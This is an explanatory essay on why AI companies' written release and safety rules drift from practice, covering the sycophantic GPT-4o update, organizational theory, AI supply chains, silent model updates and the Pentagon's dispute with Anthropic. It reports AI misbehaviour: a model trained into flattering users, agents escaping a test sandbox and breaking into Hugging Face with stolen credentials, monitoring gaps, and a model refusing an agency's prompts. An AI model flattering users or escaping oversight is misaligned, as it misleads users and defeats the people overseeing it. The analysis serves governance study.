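|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's written standards | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
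| Tests for severe risks and simulated attacks | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar dangers, for the most advanced models or risky new features | Not reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these stages measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no test that could stop a release because of it. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not yet become part of the release process.

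Another weakness of the user trial was that it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal had brought into training. A model trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well in a test of whether users approve of it. The good result therefore partly measured how well the training had worked, and was a much less independent check than it appeared.

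The hands-on testers came closest to catching the problem, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the favorable numbers, and later said it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model." It has not named the person or group who made the decision.

OpenAI concluded afterward that the launch had been "the wrong call." It had some reason to launch, since the testers' objection was vague and a company that held back every model that seemed slightly off to someone would release very few. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it would have lost little by waiting a week to find out what was bothering the testers.

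In the India test, Microsoft bypassed the people who were supposed to approve the model, but nobody bypassed the approvers of the GPT-4o update. The staff who trained it had followed the process, and the approvers had full authority to refuse it. But the approvers had no measurement of what had changed, so they could not reliably recognize that they should refuse the update. Their authority exceeded their ability, which violates a rule from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues.

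The update started reaching users on Thursday, April 24, and had reached everyone by the next day. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Staff edited its prompt late that night, then began a day-long return to the previous version, which they paced to avoid new faults. OpenAI has not explained who approved the prompt edit or how staff tested it. Haste is understandable in an emergency, but the edit went to the same hundreds of millions of people as the update, after far less review.

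### What OpenAI promised, and what is known of the results

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one.
- It would block launches on the strength of testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its other evaluations and user trials.
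- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before launch and give feedback directly.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and list their known limitations.

Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. The safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 included results for sycophancy, so the company tested for it before at least one major launch. Users can also see whether an update comes with release notes. The commitment to act on testers' impressions is much harder to verify, because a company has little reason to announce a launch it decided against. OpenAI also didn't say who would give the new approval of a model's behavior, so an outsider would not know whom to ask.

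OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 six months after these promises, and staff noticed ChatGPT's goblin habit only after the launch. This is some evidence of how well the new process worked. The habit is a much smaller problem than flattery, and OpenAI might have launched the model even if it had known about it. But a test for sycophancy would not have found it, and the next habit that training instills by accident may also be one that nobody has thought to measure.

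## Why practice drifts away from the written rules

By 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that a joint safety board would review powerful models before release. By May 2025 xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's prompt. In both cases someone went ahead without the review.

Researchers have studied for decades why organizations write rules and then work differently. Five of their explanations, from sociology, economics and safety engineering, are relevant to AI companies, although they were written about universities, a space shuttle, military helicopters and a car ferry. The repair depends on which explanation is right. Reminding staff of the rules may help a company where people have slowly forgotten them, but it will achieve little in one that wrote its rules mainly to impress outsiders. None of the five explains everything that happened at xAI and OpenAI.

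### Rules written for outsiders

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organizations adopt much of their formal structure because society expects it, whether or not it helps with the work. A company with the expected departments, officers and policies looks legitimate, which brings in resources and improves its chances of survival. The paper called these expectations myths because people accept them without checking whether they work.

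The expected structures often fit the work badly. A bus company has to serve its required routes even if hardly anyone rides, and a university has to keep certain departments however few students enroll. Enforcing every such expectation would make the organization less efficient, but openly abandoning them would lose it outside support. Managers usually respond by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting staff do the work their own way. They also avoid inspecting the work too closely, since that would expose the difference, and trust in one another's good faith instead.

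AI safety boards are plausible examples, because legislators, customers and job applicants all expect a developer to have one. Microsoft described the joint safety board to the British government a year after bypassing it in India. But the board was not only for show. It approved some GPT-4 features and not others, and Mira Murati sent it a model that might otherwise have been released without its review.

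The theory fits Grok less well. Outsiders seem to have first heard of xAI's review process for prompts when the company announced that someone had circumvented it, so the process probably did little for xAI's reputation before then.

### A boss who cannot check everything

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains the gap without assuming that anyone is insincere or disobedient. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, which includes sign-off, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss keeps the right to decide everything, but a subordinate still makes most of the decisions.

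The boss can approve one of several projects or none. At first neither she nor her subordinate knows how any of them would turn out, and some are so bad that picking one at random would be foolish. Each then investigates and learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The boss learns everything with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*.

If the boss is informed, she picks her favorite. If she is not informed but the subordinate is, he recommends his own favorite and she approves it, because on average it is better than doing nothing. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability

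(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, so that *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9. The boss signs every approved project, but she makes the decision only 20% of the time. The subordinate decides 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and nothing happens in the remaining 8% of cases.

The imbalance grows with the number of decisions. Suppose the boss has enough time to inform herself about two decisions a month, however many come to her, and *e* stays at 0.9. (Both numbers are invented.)

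| Decisions a month | *E* | (1 − *E*)*e* | Boss decides | Subordinates decide | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 2 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 2 | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.882 | 2 | 88.2 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.898 | 2 | 898.2 | 99.8 |

The table probably understates the shift, because *e* would not stay the same. If *b* is what the subordinate gains from getting his own favorite, and *g*′(*e*) is the cost to him of a little more effort, he investigates up to the point where

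(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

As *E* falls, the left side rises. He is less likely to have his work overruled, so he works more and *e* rises too.

It's reasonable for the boss to approve projects that she has not examined. Let *B* be the profit from her own favorite and α*B* the average profit from his, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his choices serve her. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

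*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

With *B* = 100, α = 0.7 and the same probabilities as before, that comes to 20 + 50.4 = 70.4. If she refused everything she had not examined, she would get only 20. Aghion and Tirole found that the best-run firm keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss has no time to interfere. They noted that a boss could not get the same effect by promising to play golf, because nobody would believe her. Checks also become more cursory when there is less time before a product becomes obsolete.

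This describes executives and routine prompt edits well. It is a poor guide to what executives should do when a few edits can cause great harm, because the basic model assumes that the subordinate's preferred proposal never loses the boss money. If one unexamined proposal in a hundred lost 10,000 and the others earned 70 on average, each approval would cost the boss about 31 on average, and she should stop approving proposals she has not read. Aghion and Tirole suggested that a boss facing such losses might build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. To do that, she would need to know which matters are important, and a one-line prompt edit may not look important.

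The model also leaves out much of what happened at xAI and OpenAI. The employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 didn't propose the change to a boss, so no busy executive approved it without scrutiny. The model also assumes that a subordinate who recommends a project always knows what it will do. The approvers of the GPT-4o update relied on information from their subordinates, but the staff who proposed the update didn't know that it made GPT-4o flatter people either.

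Where the model helps more is in explaining what the people at the top fail to hear. Suppose the subordinate knows something that would make the boss's own investigation easier. If she becomes informed, she picks her favorite, which is worth β*b* to him on average. If she doesn't, he has a chance *e* of getting his own favorite, worth *b*. He therefore gains by telling her only if

β > *e*

With *e* = 0.9, her choices would have to be worth more than 90% as much to him as his own. The people who know most have the least reason to share it, unless they trust the boss to decide much as they would. If the boss hands him the decision outright, he always gains from her knowing more, since she can no longer overrule him. (Aghion and Tirole doubted that this last result would survive in a richer model.)

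OpenAI's directors were in the boss's position with Altman. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the listener can verify, from soft information, which the listener can only take as a suggestion. Altman's statements to the directors about the safety board were soft information until Helen Toner asked for the paperwork.

### Challenger: one accepted anomaly after another

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in November 1981, after the shuttle program's second flight.

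In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol responded over four years to damage to the O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. When damage appeared, the engineers officially recorded a problem, investigated it, calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal, pointed to the second ring behind it, and formally accepted the risk. After that, only worse damage caused alarm. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular story that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule, and that the approved paperwork had changed along with the practice.

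Her second idea, structural secrecy, is that the ordinary organization of work keeps people from knowing things, even when nobody is hiding anything. Before each launch, NASA held readiness reviews at four levels. Engineers presented long technical analyses at the lowest level, and managers condensed them at every step up. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the seals colder than 53°F. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. The senior officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the argument, because the Marshall managers considered it settled at their own level.

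Vaughan's account fits the GPT-4o launch better than the economists' model does. The testers had only a vague unease, while the figures from user trials were favorable, and a hunch becomes less persuasive than a number when both are summarized. However, there is no public record of how, or in what form, the testers' comments reached the people who made the decision.

Igor Babuschkin's reassurance after the February edit to Grok sounds only a little like normalization of deviance, because xAI removed the line promptly, whereas NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings. Three months is also a short time for a habit to form. Vaughan's account doesn't help explain the exemption that Murati checked. Murati testified that Altman had told her something untrue, and structural secrecy explains how people stay ignorant without being misled.

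### The Black Hawks: units that drift separately

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, in clear weather, killing 26 people. A radar plane was also in the air, and its crew was supposed to keep track of both the fighters and the helicopters. Scott Snook, an army officer and organizational scholar, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and found no single big failure that explained it.

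The operation began in 1991 with detailed rules for keeping aircraft apart. Over three years, each unit adjusted how it followed them to suit its own work. Helicopter crews stayed on the radio frequency for the journey out instead of switching to the one the fighters used. They also sent an identification code meant for flights outside the zone, and often flew in before the fighters had swept the area. The radar crews came to treat helicopters as someone else's responsibility. The helicopters and fighters rarely needed anything from each other, so these habits caused no problems, and the written rules stayed the same.

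Snook called this practical drift, the slow uncoupling of local practice from written procedure. It became deadly when the units had to depend on each other, because each assumed the others still followed the original rules. The F-15 pilots heard no helicopters on their frequency, got no reliable friendly signal, and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi aircraft. The only person court-martialed, an officer on the radar plane, was acquitted. The case fits what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

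Grok's July 2025 failure partly fits this pattern. The staff who updated the code apparently did not know that the update would bring back instructions their colleagues had dropped. Anthropic's removal of an old workaround in August 2025 was similar. Snook's theory is a reason to check the places where one team relies on what it believes another team is doing, and the boundary between X's safety staff and xAI would have been a good one to check.

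Practical drift explains the India test less well. If OpenAI did advise against the test, as reported, Microsoft's staff had not gradually forgotten what OpenAI expected of them.

### Pressure toward the edge

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, describes all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Past one the organization goes bankrupt, past another the staff cannot cope with the work, and past the third there is an accident. Managers push practice away from bankruptcy, and workers push it away from exhaustion. Both pressures move practice toward an accident. People feel these pressures every day but usually cannot see how close they are to an accident.

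Backup defenses can make the gap between practice and the written rules harder to see. If a system has several layers of protection, someone who skips one saves time and notices no harm, so the shortcut looks safe.

One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut unless someone told him otherwise. Rasmussen showed that the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each made choices that were sensible within their own jobs, but could not see how those choices combined. He thought that if the final mistake had been prevented, another ordinary mistake would have caused the accident later. He wanted organizations to make the limits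 of safe operation visible and give people practice in recovering near them, rather than add more rules.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

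The better monitoring they wanted might have made a difference. At the end of October, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A replay is an easier test than a live one because the company already knew there was something to find.

Schedule pressure may also explain why OpenAI did not wait a week to find out what was bothering its GPT-4o testers. It does not explain the February edit to Grok, which saved no money and little effort. Rasmussen's theory is easy to apply to almost any case, because every company is under pressure. It predicts which way practice will move, but not when or at which company it will go too far.

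### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The two employees who wrote those emails did get their warning to top leadership. Whether others will do the same depends partly on what they expect to happen to them. That became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach independently. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

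When *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. In a statement on October 9, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

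Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, gave a different account of each case:

- Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still making up its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
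- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. By the letter's account he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.
- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

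All three denied being the source of a leak to *The Information* about the Astra model. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

A letter that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Altman on October 29 adds some detail. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at another organization, Redwood Research. People who value privacy often use disappearing messages, which also make it impossible to check afterward what someone shared. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

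OpenAI and the researchers disagree most sharply over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. The researchers say everyone understood the working norms until the company suddenly enforced something else, and they asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing the policies and the evidence. Both sides may be partly right. Staff may have come to share information in ways that the written policy forbade but their managers tolerated. That would be practical drift, and the company would have ended it by enforcing the written policy against people who thought they were following the rules.

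If Wang's account is accurate, her case is itself a small example of practice drifting from the written rules. She kept her access after the reason for it had ended, and the people who could have removed it did not.

How much the remaining staff tell management may depend less on the real reason for the dismissals than on what they believe it was. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate keeps quiet because he might lose a decision. If he also fears losing his job, he has more reason to keep quiet, even about things his employer would have wanted to hear. Korbak and co-authors wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That is a secondhand report from people with a grievance, and no one has published a count of concerns raised before and after the dismissals. Open disagreement also seems to have been common at OpenAI until then, since 394 employees had signed a petition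 about the pace of AI development.

The company can argue that it could hardly give outside evaluators employee-like access, as Altman promised in September, if it couldn't trust its own staff with what they learn. A firm that never enforced its information rules might share less with its safety researchers.

### When authority should move

Research on some of the most hazardous workplaces has found that departing from the written rules can be safer than following them. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). A carrier is formally a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations decisions moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank, and the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop all flights without asking anyone. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later made "deference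 to expertise" one of their principles for high-reliability organizations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

If that is right, a company that sends every decision back to the named approver could make its systems less safe. An engineer who sees a chatbot praising Hitler at 3 AM should not have to wake an executive before switching it off. The Challenger case supports this, since the people who knew most about the seals deferred to people with more authority. The GPT-4o launch does too, because authority stayed with the people named in the documents, and the testers who had noticed something had no power to hold the update.

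But the sailor's power differs from drift in ways an outsider can check. The captain knows beforehand that any sailor may stop flights, so nobody is working from an outdated idea of who is in charge. Officers review the decision afterward and do not punish a sailor for an honest mistake. When the pace drops, the ordinary hierarchy returns. It also matters that the sailor's power is to stop flights, because wrongly stopping them for ten minutes does much less harm than wrongly launching one.

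OpenAI wrote down in advance its 30-minute rule for pausing a training run or test, and the rule moves authority only for stopping. By contrast, the employee who edited Grok in February was starting something, and did so without asking anyone.

Many useful changes start something, and companies can't reserve them all for executives. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate goes ahead without prior approval and the boss can stop the project later at some cost. The boss will step in only if the harm is greater than that cost. The arrangement therefore works well for a change of tone in a prompt, which staff can undo in minutes, but badly for a change that leads someone to take harmful medical advice before anyone notices.

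An AI company can learn only so much from how an aircraft carrier is run. Researchers chose these organizations for their good safety records, so they cannot be sure that flexible authority was the cause. Carrier crews also train constantly on equipment whose dangers the navy has known for decades. With a new AI model, there may be no clear expert to defer to. The engineer who writes a prompt knows its wording better than the executive does, but may be no better at predicting how it will affect millions of conversations.

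### Seeing drift before the accident

Drift is much easier to see once something has gone wrong. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the general effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People rated the ending they had heard as more likely than people who had heard no ending did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

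Vaughan made the same complaint about the official account of the Challenger disaster. After the explosion, the link between cold weather and damaged O-rings seemed obvious. Before it, the engineers had seen damage after their coldest launch, at 53°F, but also after a warm one, at 75°F. The warnings were mixed with contrary evidence, or came so often that they seemed routine.

The same caution applies to the AI incidents. Nobody has reported how many other warnings OpenAI's executives received in the year they got the two emails that now look prophetic, or how many of those warnings came to nothing. We also can't tell whether the February edit to Grok was an early sign of the May edit, as it now seems, without knowing how often xAI's staff changed prompts without permission and caused no trouble.

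The complaint is a strong argument against blaming individuals for missing a signal, and against describing any single incident as the end of a steady slide. But drift can still be detected in advance. A company can count how many of last month's prompt edits had the approval its policy requires, whether or not any of them did harm. It can also compare the list of people who are supposed to have access with the list of those who do. These checks would give later investigators something they now lack, a record of how common violations are when nothing goes wrong. Neither xAI nor OpenAI has published such a count.

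## When control is split between the developer, the host and the customer

Most organizations that use AI buy it from someone else. They can count the prompt edits that their own staff made without approval, but not those made by their suppliers' staff.

Take the hospital with a patient chatbot. One company trained the model, and a cloud company runs it. A health-software firm wrote the system prompt, connected the chatbot to a library of medical leaflets and fine-tuned the model on sample conversations. The hospital put the result on its website, and its medical director answers for what it tells patients. Contracts vary, but the four would typically divide the work like this:

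| Party | What it can change | What it usually sees | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, built-in safeguards, retirement dates | Its own training and tests | The leaflets, and what happens to patients |
| Cloud host | Hardware, serving software, routing, extra filters | Traffic, errors and loads | How the developer trained the model |
| Software firm | System prompt, retrieval, fine-tuning, choice of version | Its own prompts and logs | Changes to the serving software or filters |
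| Hospital | Some of the leaflets, and whether to keep the chatbot on | Conversations and complaints | Most of what the other three do |

Although the hospital is the most accountable for the chatbot, it has the fewest ways to change it, and its only strong power is to switch it off.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with other companies and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

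A host can also act before the developer's reviewers do, as Microsoft did in India. Several parties can add instructions to the same conversation. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, points out that each organization in the chain sees only the prompt it wrote. If the developer tells the model to add safety warnings and the software firm tells it to be brief, neither can find the conflict by reading its own prompt.

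### Why responsibility moves along the chain

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see in its supply chain. The hospital may know which firm supplies its software but not which cloud company that firm rents from. Bovens's problem of many hands is easier to deal with inside one organization, where a chief executive can order every department to open its records. The hospital can demand records from the developer only if a contract or a law gives it the right.

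Engineers along the chain may sincerely believe that someone else is handling the risks. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many did not think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. They felt they lacked the power or knowledge to do so, or that the work belonged to the next or previous person in the chain. Modular software encourages this attitude, since a component is useful because its maker doesn't need to know what it will be used for. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is.

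According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. Sometimes they don't know that they have created a risk. Risks can also arise when components from different companies, or updates within one company, combine badly. A disclosure clause would help with secrecy, but only the software firm or the hospital can test the whole chatbot for risks that no supplier has noticed.

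The same paper would allocate responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without excusing the final user. A court would need evidence of who did what, but even researchers have little such evidence for long supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the record of which organizations depend on which as relatively underdeveloped.

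The tribunal in the Air Canada case took the simpler course of holding the deployer responsible. That helps the injured customer, who has one company to complain to, and it gives the deployer a reason to demand better terms from its suppliers. An airline may get them, but a single hospital has little hope of renegotiating a cloud company's standard contract.

### Silent updates

Suppose the medical director approves the chatbot after two months of tests, and the developer then puts a new model behind the same name. The hospital is now using a model it has not validated. The developer may not announce the change. Even if it does, its email goes to the software firm, which may not forward it to the hospital.

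*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The second drop was largely due to formatting marks that the June version put around its code and the test did not remove, so the model had not necessarily become worse at programming. But a customer's software would still have failed if it passed the code straight to another program.

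OpenAI had announced that change about two weeks before software that requested plain "gpt-4" moved to the June version. Software that requested the dated March version kept it for the time being. Requesting a dated version is called version pinning, and OpenAI recommends it for products in live use.

Developers eventually retire pinned versions. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft promised the same for generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, and 30 days for previews. Azure customers could move to each new default version automatically, move only when the old one expired, or never move, in which case their software stopped working on the retirement date. Google offered Gemini model names ending in "latest", with two weeks' notice by email before it changed the model behind them.

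Sixty days is plenty for a firm that runs an automated test suite overnight, but short for a hospital whose validation took two months and needs clinicians' time. The hospital has even less time if the software firm spends the first few weeks on its own tests.

Customers may not realize that pinning freezes only the model's weights. The supplier can still change filters, routing and serving software, and pinning would not have prevented Claude's infrastructure bugs of 2025. A pinned model also keeps its faults, so a customer who refuses every update misses the repairs.

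Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice must keep a model's documentation current and give it to downstream companies within 14 days of a request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But a customer who doesn't know that anything has changed has no particular reason to make a request.

Pinning a model version doesn't protect customers if the model itself is withdrawn. Late on a Friday in June 2026, Anthropic shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had only just released, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. Masnick (2026) reported that the trigger was a jailbreak and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced the events to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon also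 hosts Claude models for its cloud customers, so a host had helped cause the loss of a product it might have been selling.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026, two American courts faced the question of whether a supplier still controls a model after delivering it. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used dedicated Claude Gov models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted terms that allowed any lawful use.

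Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on March 3.

The government mainly argued that Anthropic could influence the model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, wrote in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on March 17. A second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that the department feared Anthropic would deliver a poisoned new version, and that real-time access was not its "true concern."

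Anthropic replied that it had no such access, and the government did not rebut its evidence in the California case. Once Claude Gov is installed on the department's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. A monitoring tool records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see them and the tool can't block anything. The model stays the same until a new version replaces it completely, after cloud companies and the department have tested the new version. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

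On this evidence, the department had far more control over its supplier than the hospital has. It decided when to install each version and could refuse one that failed its tests. The later argument about poisoned updates is harder to dismiss, since the department's tests might miss a hidden loyalty. But they might also miss one in any other developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems. The difference was that the department had stopped trusting Anthropic.

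Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He said its leaders stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's answer during a fight. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

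### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law at issue in California defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the law was aimed at covert acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She noted that many technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The department could still buy from someone else.

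The law at issue in Washington, passed in 2018, is broader. In its April *Order* (2026), the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He read the law to cover the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive.

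Katsas answered the point about access by arguing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new model, and that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber." Pinning a model works only while the aging model is good enough, which may not be long for armed forces facing capable opponents. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

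Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" with words such as "sabotage," and she took it to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes has not committed such acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning has some merit. Every developer shapes its models in training, and most forbid some uses, so almost any of them might qualify under the majority's reading. Only the Secretary's judgment would spare them. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

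The best case for the government is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It says a company may turn down the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. That is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a weaker reason to call the company a security risk, because a contract that forbids a use, which customers can read before they sign, is different from a hidden ability to change what the model does.

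*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, according to government lawyers, the designation under the California law would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. This limit is odd because a poisoned model could plant flaws in that software.

The rulings can stand together because the Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. One designation is void and the other remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) concluded from three earlier cases that it would probably grant the request, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

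The department can also try to buy the control it wants. In August 2025 it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). The department needs rights from the contractor to modify and upgrade such systems, with or without the contractor's involvement. It would also need people who can retrain a large model.

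### Downloadable weights

Some developers give that control to everyone by publishing a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, keep the same version for as long as they like, and fine-tune it without asking. The developer can't patch the copies, filter their answers or take them back.

In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the R1 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The original avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity retrained the model on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions about them, and DeepSeek had no say. The same freedom to retrain a model allows someone to remove its refusal to help with a crime, and the developer may never find out.

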